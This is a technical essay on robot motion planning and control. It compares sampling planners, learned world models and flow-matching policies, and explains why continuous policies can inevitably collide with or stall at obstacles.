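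V(s) ← max over a of [ u(s, a) + (β/N) · Σ V(s_k) · p(s_k | s, a) ],

where u is the reward for one step and p the transition density. The sum estimates the average value of the next state. Once the program has values for the N points, the same formula gives the value of any other state, so it doesn't need to interpolate, a step that itself suffers from the curse of dimensionality. The expected error of one update shrinks as 1/√N in any number of dimensions.

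For a finite set of actions, Rust concludes that an expected error of ε takes computation of at most the order of

d⁴ / ((1 − β)⁸ · ε⁴),

whereas a deterministic method needs

1 / ((1 − β)² · ε)^(2d).

With the arm's 14 state dimensions, halving ε multiplies the first expression by 16 and the second by about 268 million. This doesn't contradict Chow and Tsitsiklis's lower bound, because the adversary in their proof has to know which queries the program will make, which is impossible if the program chooses them at random.

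*A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”* (Bray, 2022) shows that Rust's result requires nearly all state variables to behave almost like independent uniform random numbers, redrawn at each step. This is because the method needs the peak of the density p to grow no faster than a polynomial in d. If each variable's next value is confined to half its range, the density is 2 for each variable and 2^d for all of them together. So only about log d variables can depend meaningfully on the past. *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density* (Bray, 2021) shows that sampling more densely in some regions doesn't help in general, because nearly all variables must then behave like draws from the chosen sampling distribution.

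An arm differs because its next position depends heavily on its present one. If each of its 14 variables stays within a tenth of its range during one step, the reachable region is 10^−14 of the total volume. A billion uniformly random states would then have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one from that region.

Bray's objection applies to Rust's algorithm, not to every randomised algorithm. Beck, Jentzen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations*, estimate values by nested simulation from a given state, and the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state dimensions. But their method also requires a finite set of actions. Its basic sample size M must be at least 4·|A|²/(1 − β)², where |A| is the number of actions. For ten actions and β = 0.9, the minimum M is 40,000, and two levels of simulation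 take at least M², or 1.6 billion, transitions. Ten commands for each of seven joints give 10^7 actions, which raises the minimum M to 4 × 10^16.

Rust notes that randomisation can't remove the curse of dimensionality in general when actions are continuous, because such problems include every hard problem of continuous optimisation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat this point for non-convex optimisation, where step-by-step improvement can end at a solution that is only locally best. They call the general applicability of randomisation "debated" and cite Bray.

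### Sampling action sequences in a learned model

A robot needs a good action only for the state it is in. In model predictive control, the robot plans H steps ahead from that state and executes the first action or the first few. It then measures its new state and plans again.

Planning by sampling needs a model of the dynamics, but there is no exact formula for how a block slides when a robot arm pushes it. A learned model, or world model, is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so the planner can use it like a simulator. Some world models predict a compressed form of the state, called a latent state, instead.

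The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches for a good action sequence. With seven joints and ten steps, a sequence is a list of 70 numbers.

1. Choose a mean and a standard deviation for each number.
2. Draw several hundred sequences from these normal distributions.
3. Run each sequence through the model and score the result.
4. Keep the best sequences, for example the top tenth.
5. Set the means and standard deviations to those of the sequences kept, and return to step 2.

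Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, keeps bad sequences too but gives them little weight. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast World Planner*, describe the form now common with learned models. If sequence i has predicted return G_i, its weight is

w_i = exp(G_i/λ) / Σ exp(G_j/λ),

and the new mean is the sum of all sequences, each multiplied by its weight. The temperature λ determines how strongly the planner prefers high returns. In practice a planner draws hundreds of sequences, but three are enough to show the effect. The table gives their returns and the sideways movement of the hand in the first step.

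| Predicted return | First movement | Weight, λ = 0.1 | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 mm | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 2 mm | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 7 | −6 mm | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Weighted mean | | 4.0 mm | 3.1 mm | 0.5 mm |

At a low temperature the planner nearly copies the best sample, while at a high temperature it nearly takes the plain average, so even the worst sample has a large effect. The planner also updates the standard deviation, which becomes 1.9 mm with λ = 1. It then draws the next round of samples from a distribution centred on 3.1 mm with that spread.

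### The average of two detours

If a box 100 mm wide is directly in the hand's path, one sequence might pass 80 mm to the left of the box's centre and another 80 mm to the right, each with a return of 10. A third goes straight ahead, hits the box and gets a return of −90. The weights are 0.5, 0.5 and practically 0, so the new mean is 0 mm, in the middle of the box. The planner gives the colliding sequence almost no weight, but still arrives at the same path by averaging the two good ones.

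A slight preference for one side still leaves the mean inside the box. If the left detour has a return of 10 and the right one 9, with λ = 1, the mean lies only 37 mm to the left. The returns must differ by about 1.5 before the mean clears the edge. CEM has the same problem if it keeps sequences from both sides.

Further rounds usually help. After the tie, the standard deviation is 80 mm, so about half of the next samples miss the box. By chance, the samples that pass on one side will score a little better, and the distribution drifts to that side and narrows. But if the planner stops after a few rounds, the mean may still point at the box. The planner can guard against this by running the mean through the model before using it, or by executing one of the sampled sequences instead.

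Kong and colleagues trace the problem to the single normal distribution, which can't represent two separate groups of good sequences. Their planner, SWAN, maintains several distributions and refines each separately. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, it reached an average return of 688 with four rounds of refinement, while PO-MPC, another MPPI planner, reached 604 with eight. SWAN also trains its policy differently, which accounts for part of the gain. On a task in which a simulated dog runs, Kong and colleagues changed only the distribution, and using several worked better than using a single normal distribution. These returns come from three training runs per method and don't measure collision rates.

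### A learned value beyond the horizon

Longer plans cost more and accumulate more prediction error, so TD-MPC2, a widely used planner of this type, looks only a few steps ahead and estimates the rest. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, describe its parts. An encoder turns the observation into a latent state z, a dynamics network predicts the next latent state, and a reward network R predicts the reward for each step. The planner scores a sequence of H actions by

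Σ β^h · R(z_h, a_h) + β^H · V(z_H),

with the sum running over h from 0 to H − 1. V is the estimated return from the end of the plan onwards. It comes from a set of networks, the critics, which learn by temporal differences: after each recorded step, their estimate moves towards the observed reward plus β times their own estimate for the next state.

TD-MPC2 also trains a policy, which supplies some of the action sequences that MPPI starts from and selects the actions for which the critics estimate future returns. MPPI improves on these sequences, and the robot executes only the first action of the result.

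The usual horizon is three steps. At 20 commands a second, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 75 mm in that time. A box 200 mm away affects the score only through V, so the planner can account for it only as well as the critics estimate V. Kong and colleagues describe another source of error. The critics learn from data collected by the planner but calculate future returns as if the policy controlled the robot. If the planner and the policy behave differently, those values are wrong for the robot under the planner's control.

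Boyalakuntla and colleagues reduce the terminal value when the critics disagree, which steers the planner away from states whose value is uncertain. They also change how the critics and the policy learn. The average return on a simulated hurdle task rose from 199 with the planner they built on to 466, with a standard deviation of 200 between training runs. On a running task, it fell from 852 to 658. They treat disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty, not a calibrated estimate of the error. Critics trained on similar data can all make the same mistake.

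### Search trees with continuous actions

A search tree can keep the left and right detours on separate branches, so it never averages them. The usual form, Monte Carlo tree search, tries each available action at a node and then runs more simulations of the promising ones. With continuous actions, it could keep trying new actions forever and never look past the first step.

Progressive widening limits the number of actions at a node to k·N^α, where N is the number of visits to that node and α lies between 0 and 1. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, a node can have up to 10 actions after 100 visits and up to 100 actions after 10,000 visits. A simpler method draws a fixed number of actions from a learned policy and searches only among those.

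Either way, the tree compares a finite set of actions at each node, but the actions can be any real numbers, and the set can differ between nodes. For seven joints, 100 actions is a sparse sample, since a regular grid of that size would have fewer than two values per joint. The result therefore depends heavily on where the samples come from. If the policy never generates a braking action, for example, the tree has no braking branch.

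### Seventy dimensions

Suppose a sequence of 70 numbers succeeds when every number falls within a favourable part of its range. If that part is 90% of the range, about one random sequence in 1,600 succeeds, and a few thousand samples are enough. At 80% it is one in 6 million, and at 50% one in 10^21. For any number of samples, there are problems in which a planner will almost certainly find nothing useful. Its best sample also doesn't show how much better the best plan would be.

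Refinement greatly reduces the search's computation when small improvements lead towards a good plan, because each round only has to find sequences slightly better than the last ones. It fails when the robot must first do something that appears to make matters worse, such as moving away from a block to get behind it.

A warm start spreads the refinement of a plan over successive commands. After executing the first of ten actions, the planner shifts the other nine forward, adds a guess for the tenth, and starts the next search from that plan. At 20 commands a second with six rounds each, the plan gets 120 rounds of refinement a second. But if the old plan was on the wrong side of an obstacle, the new search starts there too.

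Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026), in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, measured how the number of samples affects CEM's success on Push-T, a task in which a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block. They limited the number of one-step model predictions CEM could make each time it planned. With 750 predictions it solved none of 50 problems, with 15,000 it solved 43, and with 45,000 it solved 46. On a task with a narrow doorway, CEM solved 44 of 50 problems with both 15,000 and 45,000 predictions.

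### Errors that more samples cannot remove

Drawing more samples reduces sampling error, which is the gap between the plan that the search finds and the best plan in the model. But it can worsen the effect of model error, which is the difference between what the model predicts and what the robot does.

Suppose every candidate plan would earn a return of 0, but the model's predictions are off by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 candidates will appear to earn about 1.5, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. The search selects for overestimates, and a longer search finds larger ones. If the model fails to predict contact with the box, the planner may choose the path through it.

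In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) examined such errors in models that work with camera images. They took states far from the goal and changed them very slightly in the direction that most improved the prediction. From the altered states, the model predicted that the robot would reach the goal in a single step without acting. A planner that can adjust states freely may find one of these false shortcuts instead of a real plan.

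With a known model, RRT tests each movement for collisions. Gao and colleagues have no such test in their learned model. They rely on the model to predict that the robot won't move into obstacles, and they correct its errors by replanning. Frequent replanning keeps prediction errors from accumulating over a long plan, but it can't undo a collision in the next few steps that the model failed to predict.

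### Trees and gradients in 2026

Gao and colleagues tested whether the older tree methods work inside a learned model. They used an unmodified DINO-WM, a world model that predicts compressed features of camera images. One planner was an RRT that grew through the latent states. The other, KPIECE, projects each latent state onto a few dimensions, divides these into cells, and expands the tree from sparsely visited cells. The cells form a grid, but KPIECE uses it only to decide where to explore, and the model still predicts from the full latent state.

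A tree search can return only actions it has sampled, so a short CEM run refined the chosen sequence. On Push-T, KPIECE with refinement solved 49 of 50 problems, compared with 46 for CEM, 45 for MPPI and 31 for Monte Carlo tree search. Its median planning time on solved problems was 3.4 seconds, compared with 13.3 for CEM. On a harder rope task, KPIECE with refinement solved 25 problems, compared with 23 for CEM and 10 for MPPI.

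A real arm also pushed a 50 mm cube across a table, using a model trained on about eight hours of the robot's own data. Over 30 problems, the refined RRT succeeded 29 times, and CEM and MPPI 23 times each. In the ten problems where the arm had to go around the cube before pushing it, the refined RRT succeeded 9 times and the others 5 times each. With so few problems, a gap that large would appear about 14% of the time between two equally good methods. CEM and MPPI ran without warm starts, which many controllers use. A run counted as a success if the cube ended within 25 mm of its target and the hand stayed within an allowed area, so the success rate doesn't measure contact forces or collisions.

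Psenka and colleagues instead used the model's gradients, which give the direction in which to change each action. Ordinary gradient descent passes these gradients back through the whole predicted sequence, and over many steps they can become extremely large or small. Their planner, GRASP, treats the intermediate states as separate unknowns and penalises any mismatch between each state and the model's prediction from the previous one, so it can work on all steps at once. Random noise in the states helps it find detours, and it ignores gradients with respect to input states to avoid the false shortcuts. Periodically, it runs the actions through the model from the true starting state and corrects them.

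On Push-T, with 500 trials for each setting, the success rates were:

| Planner | 40 steps | 50 steps | 60 steps | 70 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 61.4% | 30.2% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Gradient descent | 51.0% | 37.6% | 16.4% | 12.0% | 6.4% |
| GRASP | 59.0% | 43.4% | 26.2% | 16.0% | 10.4% |

GRASP has an advantage at long horizons, but it still fails in about nine of ten trials at 80 steps. At 20 steps CEM did better, succeeding in 96.0% of trials against GRASP's 89.2%. Without the periodic correction, GRASP's success rate at 40 steps fell from 59.0% to 1.6%. These rates count success inside the learned model, even when a plan succeeds by exploiting a model error, so they are evidence of how well each method searches but not of how a robot would perform.

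### Discrete parts of learned models

Learned models can contain discrete parts, of which numerical precision mattered least in these tests. When Gao and colleagues switched DINO-WM from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, its predictions changed by about 0.25%. CEM solved 46 of 50 Push-T problems instead of 45 and ran 3.4 times as fast.

Some models also use categorical latent states, which consist of choices from finite lists. DreamerV3, a world model used to train policies, describes part of each state by 32 variables with 32 possible values each in its original configuration. That allows about 10^48 combinations, and another part of the state is continuous. The network learns what the categories stand for, so they don't correspond to equal-sized cells in space. Its predecessor, DreamerV2, scored lower on most of the Atari games tested when normally distributed numbers replaced the categories. These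 games have discrete actions and no physical contact, so the result is weak evidence about robots.

TD-MPC2 keeps its latent state continuous but divides predicted rewards and values into bins. Its networks output a probability for each bin, and the prediction is the average of the bin values weighted by these probabilities. For example, with bins at 10 and 12, probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 give 10.5. The spacing of the bins therefore doesn't limit the resolution of the prediction, but the network can't represent a penalty beyond the last bin. Bins make training easier when rewards vary greatly in size, because the training error depends less on their scale. Boyalakuntla and colleagues keep this method in their modified planner, so their results don't isolate its effect.

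A categorical latent state could be dangerous if it were the same for a hand 2 mm from the box and one 10 mm away, since no planner could tell them apart. But a continuous latent state can also lose this distinction if the model's training doesn't reward keeping it.

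## Policies that generate motion without search

Most of a search's computing time goes to motions that the robot never makes. Many robots now skip the search and use a trained network that takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs the motion directly.

### One evaluation, one action

A policy network is a fixed series of calculations. It multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this layer by layer. For the arm, the last layer outputs seven decimal numbers, one target angle per joint.

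In behaviour cloning, the weights come from supervised learning on an expert's recorded actions. Given pairs of an observation o_i and the expert's action u_i, training reduces

Σ ‖π(o_i) − u_i‖²,

where π(o_i) is the network's output. Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network usually outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the robot tries an action drawn from it. If the outcome is better than expected, training shifts the mean towards that action, and if it is worse, away from it. After training, the robot can simply execute the mean. On the humanoid in *CLIFT* (2026), for example, a controller trained this way keeps the robot balanced while it turns arm targets and walking speeds into joint commands.

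Both methods compare good and bad actions during training. The finished policy needs one pass through the network per action.

Training with squared error can fail when the expert does different things in the same situation. If half the demonstrations pass the box on the left and half on the right, the output that minimises the average error heads for the middle of the box, like MPPI's average of two detours. To avoid this, a policy has to represent both detours and pick one.

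### From noise to a motion

Diffusion policies do this by learning to remove noise. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced the method for robots that act from camera images, reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on 15 manipulation tasks. In training, the program adds random noise to a recorded action sequence, and the network learns to estimate that noise, as *Crossway Diffusion* (2023) describes. To generate a motion, the policy starts from pure noise A^K and repeats the update

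A^(k−1) = α·(A^k − γ·ε_θ(O, A^k, k) + fresh noise)

until it reaches A^0. This is the form that *Optimizing Active Perception for Learning Simultaneous Viewpoint Selection and Manipulation* (2024) gives. Here O is the observation, ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, and α and γ are fixed numbers. The result is an action chunk, a sequence of actions predicted at once, some or all of which the robot executes before the policy looks again.

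Most of the recent models below use a close relative called flow matching. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper on Xiaomi's robot model, writes out the whole procedure. Let a be a recorded chunk, ε a chunk of random noise, and τ a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two:

a_τ = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε.

At τ = 0 this is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the recorded motion. The variable τ has nothing to do with the robot's clock and only measures progress from noise to motion. As τ increases, the mixture moves from ε to a in a straight line with velocity a − ε. The network v_θ learns to predict that velocity from the observation o, the mixture and τ, by reducing the average of

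‖v_θ(o, a_τ, τ) − (a − ε)‖².

The trained network is a velocity field: for any noisy chunk and any τ, it gives the direction and speed in which to change the chunk. To generate a motion, the policy draws new noise and follows the field in small steps, a procedure known as Euler integration:

a_(τ+Δτ) = a_τ + Δτ·v_θ(o, a_τ, τ).

Xiaomi's model takes five steps of 0.2. In training it samples τ unevenly, so about 65% of the examples fall in the noisier half. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) also favours noisy examples, on the grounds that the noisier stages are harder and more informative.

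### Five steps around a box

Suppose the action is a single number, the sideways position in millimetres at which the hand passes the box. This number is 80 in half of the demonstrations and −80 in the other half. The box extends from −50 to 50. The noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 80.

At τ = 0.4, a demonstration of 80 and noise of −40 give a mixture of 8 mm and a target velocity of 120. A demonstration of −80 and noise of 66.7 give the same mixture, but a target velocity of −146.7. Because the same mixture can come from either demonstration, the network learns the average velocity, weighted by how likely each demonstration is. That average is 1.4, which is almost no movement. Flow matching therefore also averages, but it averages velocities while either side is still possible. Later in the process, the mixture nearly always determines the side.

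In this example one can calculate the perfect velocity field:

v(x, τ) = (m − x)/(1 − τ), with m = 80·tanh( τx / (80·(1 − τ)²) ).

The number m is the average demonstration compatible with x, the current value. Starting from noise of 40 mm, five steps give:

| τ | Value x | Average m | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 mm | 0.0 mm | −40.0 |
| 0.2 | 32.0 mm | 9.9 mm | −27.6 |
| 0.4 | 26.5 mm | 28.2 mm | 2.8 |
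| 0.6 | 27.0 mm | 68.3 mm | 103.0 |
| 0.8 | 47.7 mm | 80.0 mm | 161.7 |
| 1 | 80.0 mm | | |

The value first drifts towards the middle, then commits to one side. Followed exactly, the field would carry every positive starting value to 80 mm and every negative one to −80 mm. Larger steps miss this, because the velocity changes during a step and the calculation holds it constant:

| Steps | Result from a start of 40 mm | Share of noise draws that end inside the box |
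|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 mm | 100% |
| 2 | 37 mm | 54% |
| 3 | 75 mm | 17% |
| 5 | 80 mm | 1.8% |
| 10 | 80 mm | 0.01% |

With one step, the policy is back to the average of the demonstrations.

This integration error is separate from the rounding of the action. With two steps the result is off by 43 mm, and storing it with more digits doesn't reduce that error. If the program stores the final value as a fraction of 80 mm in the 16-bit format with seven fraction bits, neighbouring values just below 80 mm are 0.3 mm apart, so rounding shifts the result by at most about 0.16 mm, however many steps the program took. Flow matching therefore discretises the artificial time τ, but the action it outputs can still take any value the number format allows.

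More steps also can't correct errors in the velocity field the network has learned. One such error is unavoidable here, because a network's output changes continuously with its input, and so does the result of any fixed number of Euler steps. If some noise values lead to 80 and others to −80, some values in between must lead to 0. Training can make the share of such values tiny but can't eliminate it.

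### Models with continuous action heads

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, released π0.7 in April 2026. According to its list of releases, customers have been able to run its latest models through a test service since October. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model with about five billion parameters, 860 million of which belong to an action expert, a smaller network that generates the motion by flow matching. The action expert produces a chunk of 50 commands in five integration steps. Most of the company's robots run at 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new chunk. A simple feedback controller below the model tracks the commanded targets.

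Success rates are often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, the model folded shirts on a type of arm for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, while ten experienced human operators, also new to folding shirts with that arm, succeeded in 80.6%. Ai and colleagues caution that, with so much training data, it is hard to tell which tasks are really new.

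Xiaomi trained its model on more than 100,000 hours of motion recorded with hand-held grippers, then on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data. The model succeeded in 75% of attempts at four dexterous tasks, with under ten hours of extra data per task on average, compared with 40% for π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence.

Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 has three billion parameters and also outputs continuous values. NVIDIA (2026) measured its speed with four denoising steps. GR00T N1.7's successor, GR00T 2, predicts a video of the next few seconds together with the movements that would produce it. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), GR00T 2 averaged 40% success on 50 tasks with no demonstrations on the robot, 71% with one and 95% with five. Nvidia chose the 50 from tasks on which the model had already exceeded 80% success after five demonstrations,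 so the 95% partly reflects that selection. A smaller version that runs on board a humanoid takes 124 milliseconds per prediction.

Running the network for every integration step takes time. *MambaAct* (2026) replaced the action expert of π0.5 with one a tenth of the size, which cut the time for these steps by 58.8% on a real robot. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's recent actions instead of from noise. By contrast, Yashima, Seno and colleagues (2026), in *HIFLOW*, generate a coarse version of the motion and refine it at three further scales, with 25 steps at each scale. A chunk of eight actions takes 104 network passes, most of them through a small network. They see no need for action tokens, because a robot action is usually a list of only 7 to 14 numbers.

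Nearly all of these figures come from the developers, and they are success rates, not collision rates.

### Is this planning?

Developers use the word "planning" freely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises "long-horizon planning". Much of this planning concerns the order of subtasks. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, one model plans the steps of a task and a vision-language-action model produces the movements. Whether the movements themselves are planned depends on what the controller does when it chooses an action.

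A reactive policy outputs only the next command. A policy that generates a trajectory commits to the next second or so of motion, which lets it coordinate a reach with the grasp that follows. A controller that compares alternatives predicts the outcomes of several candidate motions and uses those predictions to choose one. The planners in the previous sections all compared alternatives in some form, while a flow policy generates a trajectory.

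Denoising moves the motion towards what the demonstrators were likely to do, not towards a better predicted outcome. One could still call it a search, since *Diffusion Policy* describes it as iterative optimisation at the time of decision. Xiaomi's model looks more like search because its language backbone predicts several candidate chunks and a score for each. But the scores estimate each candidate's distance from the demonstrated motion. They are used to speed up training, and the network that generates the motion does not receive them.

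Planners and policies that don't search can behave differently when a familiar route is blocked. Suppose every demonstration was recorded with both sides of a box open, and then a board closes the left side. A planner that knows the board's position rejects the left route because the predicted path touches the board. A flow policy has learned from the demonstrations that left and right are equally common. It will still go left half the time unless the unfamiliar image of the board happens to change the velocity field in the right way. A reactive policy may also start to the left and then meet the board, a situation for which it has no examples.

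A planner with a learned model may also fail this test if its model doesn't predict the contact with the board. A policy trained on thousands of other blocked routes may well take the open route, so a single success would not show that the policy compares routes. A series of new layouts in which the open route becomes steadily longer and less like the demonstrations would be more informative.

A flow policy can easily become part of a planner that draws several chunks from different noise, checks each for collisions, and executes one that passes. However, the check can only select from the chunks drawn, which will seldom include a motion that the policy hardly ever generates. If half the policy's chunks go right, eight draws all go left only one time in 256. If 99% of the demonstrations went left and the policy reproduces this proportion, eight draws all go left 92% of the time.

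### A compressed planner?

A policy can reasonably be called a compressed planner. A robot that looks up its actions in a table computed by value iteration no longer needs to search, and a network can store such results more compactly and extend them to similar states. If the demonstrators thought about their routes, the policy has learned what they worked out. In the shirt-folding test, π0.7 gripped the cloth vertically, which suited the larger arm, although the operators in its training data had often tilted the gripper.

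However, the policy can't account for a new penalty, such as one for crossing a wet patch on the table, unless its inputs and training cover it. It also gains little from extra computing time. A planner can use that time to draw more samples and find motions that score better in its model, whereas extra integration steps only make a flow policy follow its learned velocity field more accurately. Once the integration error is small, further steps change almost nothing.

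The cleanest comparison of a policy with and without search comes from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017), which trained its network to predict the moves that its own tree search selected. Adding search to the trained network raised its rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. Without search, the network was still only about 90 points weaker than the AlphaGo version that had used search to beat the European champion, so a great deal of planning does fit into a network. Go's exact rules also give the search a perfect model, which a robot doesn't have.

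*Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a news report on GR00T 2, describes experiments in which a reasoning model split toy assembly into stages and monitored progress, but did not search over motions. GR00T 2 completed 97 or 98 of 100 assemblies with the reasoning model, depending on the toy, compared with 71 to 84 without it. Part of the gain may come from noticing failures rather than planning ahead. The reasoning was also slow. Infobae reports that in a rubbish-sorting task, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions.

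Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 with and without a second model that generates images of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The second model made little difference on short new tasks, but it was critical when the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, because all the training data showed the opposite direction. This experiment is the closest of these to the blocked route, since the behaviour in the data was wrong for the task. But the image model generates one future and doesn't compare several.

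"Compressed planner" is therefore a fair description of a policy in situations like those it was trained on, provided that good planning produced the training data. The term is misleading if it suggests that the policy will find a way around an obstacle it has never encountered. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists tasks outside the training distribution as a weakness and recommends separate low-level controllers for collision-free motion planning.

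### What universal approximation guarantees

If a network can store a planner's answers, one might hope that a large enough network stores all of them correctly. Universal approximation theorems seem to promise this. In a standard version, f is any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and δ is any positive tolerance. Then there is a network g with one hidden layer such that

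|f(x) − g(x)| < δ for every x in the set.

The theorem covers every state, including the dangerous ones, but it only proves that a suitable network exists. It doesn't guarantee that training will find one and, in this form, doesn't limit how large the network must be. Nobody knows whether the network on a particular robot is a suitable one.

The function must also be continuous, but the best route often changes abruptly with a small change in the input. If the shortest detour switches from −80 to 80 mm as the hand's starting position crosses the middle of the box, any continuous network is off by at least 80 mm somewhere near the switch. A policy that also controls forward speed can avoid a collision in these cases by stopping, but then the hand doesn't reach the cup.

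Training measures a policy's average error over recorded examples, which can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. Suppose a policy is off by 80 mm in one situation, which makes up 0.01% of all moments, and is perfect otherwise. Its average error is 0.008 mm. If the training data consist of 10,000 independently drawn moments, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows that situation, in which case the training error would not reveal the fault.

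## Why a continuous policy can be unsafe

A policy whose output changes continuously with its input can still drive the hand into an obstacle, even with no grid, no action tokens and unlimited numerical precision. In some layouts, it must do so from at least one starting point because it is continuous.

### A start that leads into the obstacle

Suppose the hand crosses the table at a fixed forward speed towards a pillar that is too tall to reach over and extends from −50 to 50 mm. Let s be the hand's sideways position at the start and F(s) its sideways position when it reaches the pillar. A hand that starts at −100 mm should pass on the left and one that starts at 100 mm on the right, so

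F(−100) < −50 and F(100) > 50.

If the policy is deterministic and the dynamics are also continuous, the state after each step is a continuous function of the state before it. F composes a finite number of these functions, so it is continuous. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function takes every value between any two of its values. Some start s between −100 and 100 mm therefore gives F(s) = 0, and from there the hand hits the middle of the pillar.

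The hand also hits the pillar from nearby starts. If F has Lipschitz constant L, the colliding starts form a band at least 100/L mm wide. Suppose the starts are spread evenly over 200 mm. With L = 10, the band is at least 10 mm wide, so at least one run in 20 collides. With L = 10,000, the band could be as narrow as 0.01 mm, and the guaranteed collision rate falls to one run in 20,000.

A policy can narrow the band of colliding starts by steering away from the dividing line more sharply. If every step doubles the hand's distance from that line, L exceeds 16,000 after 14 steps. In a contracting system, by contrast, paths that start 1 mm apart stay within 1 mm of each other, so they can't pass on opposite sides of the pillar. This damping is useful once the robot has chosen a route, but at a fork it widens the band.

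A third dimension doesn't always help. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) considers an aeroplane that can climb, dive or turn to avoid a balloon. He takes a rectangle of starting positions so large that from each edge the plane passes the balloon on that edge's side. For starts along the edges, the plane's positions as it passes the balloon form a loop around it. As the rectangle shrinks to a point, the loop shrinks continuously too, so at some stage it must cross the balloon, which means the plane hits the balloon from some starting position. A low box on a table is easier to avoid because the hand can pass over it from every start, so the policy never has to divide the starts between two sides.

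### Stopping in front of the obstacle

A hand that can stop may get stuck instead of hitting the pillar. Suppose it moves on a circular track around the pillar, with the cup at one point on the track. To reach the cup, it should move clockwise from one side and anticlockwise from the other. If its velocity varies continuously with position, the velocity must be zero somewhere on the long way round between the two sides, and a hand that starts at that point stays there.

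Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates the problem with a dog that must choose which way to go around an obstacle to reach a cat. The general result is a theorem by Milnor. If a smooth controller that depends only on the present state makes the goal stable, the set of starting points from which it reaches the goal can be smoothly stretched into ordinary space, which has no holes. A table with a pillar on it has a hole where the pillar stands, so such a controller must fail from some starting points.

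Brockett's condition extends the difficulty to some systems without obstacles. If a continuous controller stabilises the goal, then states and actions near the goal must be able to produce every sufficiently small velocity. Sontag's example is a shopping cart with heading θ, driving speed u₁ and turning speed u₂. Its position and heading change at the rates

(u₁ cos θ, u₁ sin θ, u₂).

With θ near zero, the cart can't move purely sideways, because the first rate is zero only when u₁ is zero, which makes the second rate zero too. It can still reach a point one metre to its side by turning and driving. But no continuous rule based only on its current position and heading can bring it to rest at the goal from every nearby start.

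Designers of continuous controllers often accept some stuck points and try to make them harmless. A navigation function assigns a height to each free position, with its minimum at the goal, and the robot moves downhill. When the obstacles are round, the function has at least one saddle point per obstacle, a known result restated in *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023). The robot can get stuck at a saddle point because the surface is level there, although it rises in some directions and falls in others. If the starting positions that lead to saddle points have zero total area, the robot reaches the goal from almost everywhere. *A Smooth Penalty-Based Feedback Law for Reactive Obstacle Avoidance with Convergence Guarantees* (2025) describes a smooth controller with this property.

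The obstacle's shape also affects whether the robot gets stuck. In *Real-Time Sensor-Based Feedback Control for Obstacle Avoidance in Unknown Environments* (2024), the robot gets around a strongly curved obstacle, but a flat or non-convex one can draw it to the point where it gets stuck.

Even an unstable stuck point causes delays. Suppose the distance from the dividing line grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every second. A hand that starts 1 mm from the line takes 3.9 seconds to get 50 mm away, and one that starts 0.001 mm away takes 10.8 seconds. The delay grows without bound as the starting point gets closer to the line, so no fixed time limit is long enough for every starting point.

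### Buridan's Principle

Lamport generalises this as Buridan's principle, which states that no device can always make a discrete decision from a continuous input within a bounded time. The principle is named after Buridan's ass, which starves halfway between two bales of hay because it cannot choose between them. The principle assumes that a physical system's later state depends continuously on its earlier state, so it applies to people and circuits as well as neural networks.

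A driver at a railway crossing must either wait or cross before a train arrives. If he arrives early he crosses, and if he arrives late he waits. Since the car's position when the train comes varies continuously with the driver's arrival time, some arrival times leave the car on the track. A rule to stop when in doubt doesn't help, because the driver must then decide whether he is in doubt. Lamport concedes that such accidents must be very rare, but says nobody knows whether that means once in an eon or once a year.

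A driver approaching a tree can do better by reducing his speed continuously the more directly he is heading for the tree, so that he stops before he could hit it. He may then take a long time to choose a side, but a long delay is much less likely than a crash would have been if he didn't stop. The same approach works for a robot that can safely stand still, but not for a drone that has to keep moving.

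### Switching, memory and randomness

The simplest way to avoid the collision is a discontinuous rule that steers left if s is negative and right otherwise. F then jumps from one side of the pillar to the other, so the intermediate value theorem no longer applies. In this case, a discrete decision removes a danger that a continuous policy can't avoid.

The sensor circuit still has to turn a continuous voltage into a bit, and it can remain between 0 and 1. But Lamport notes that in a well-designed circuit, the probability that it has not settled falls exponentially with time, so that probability is negligible after a short wait.

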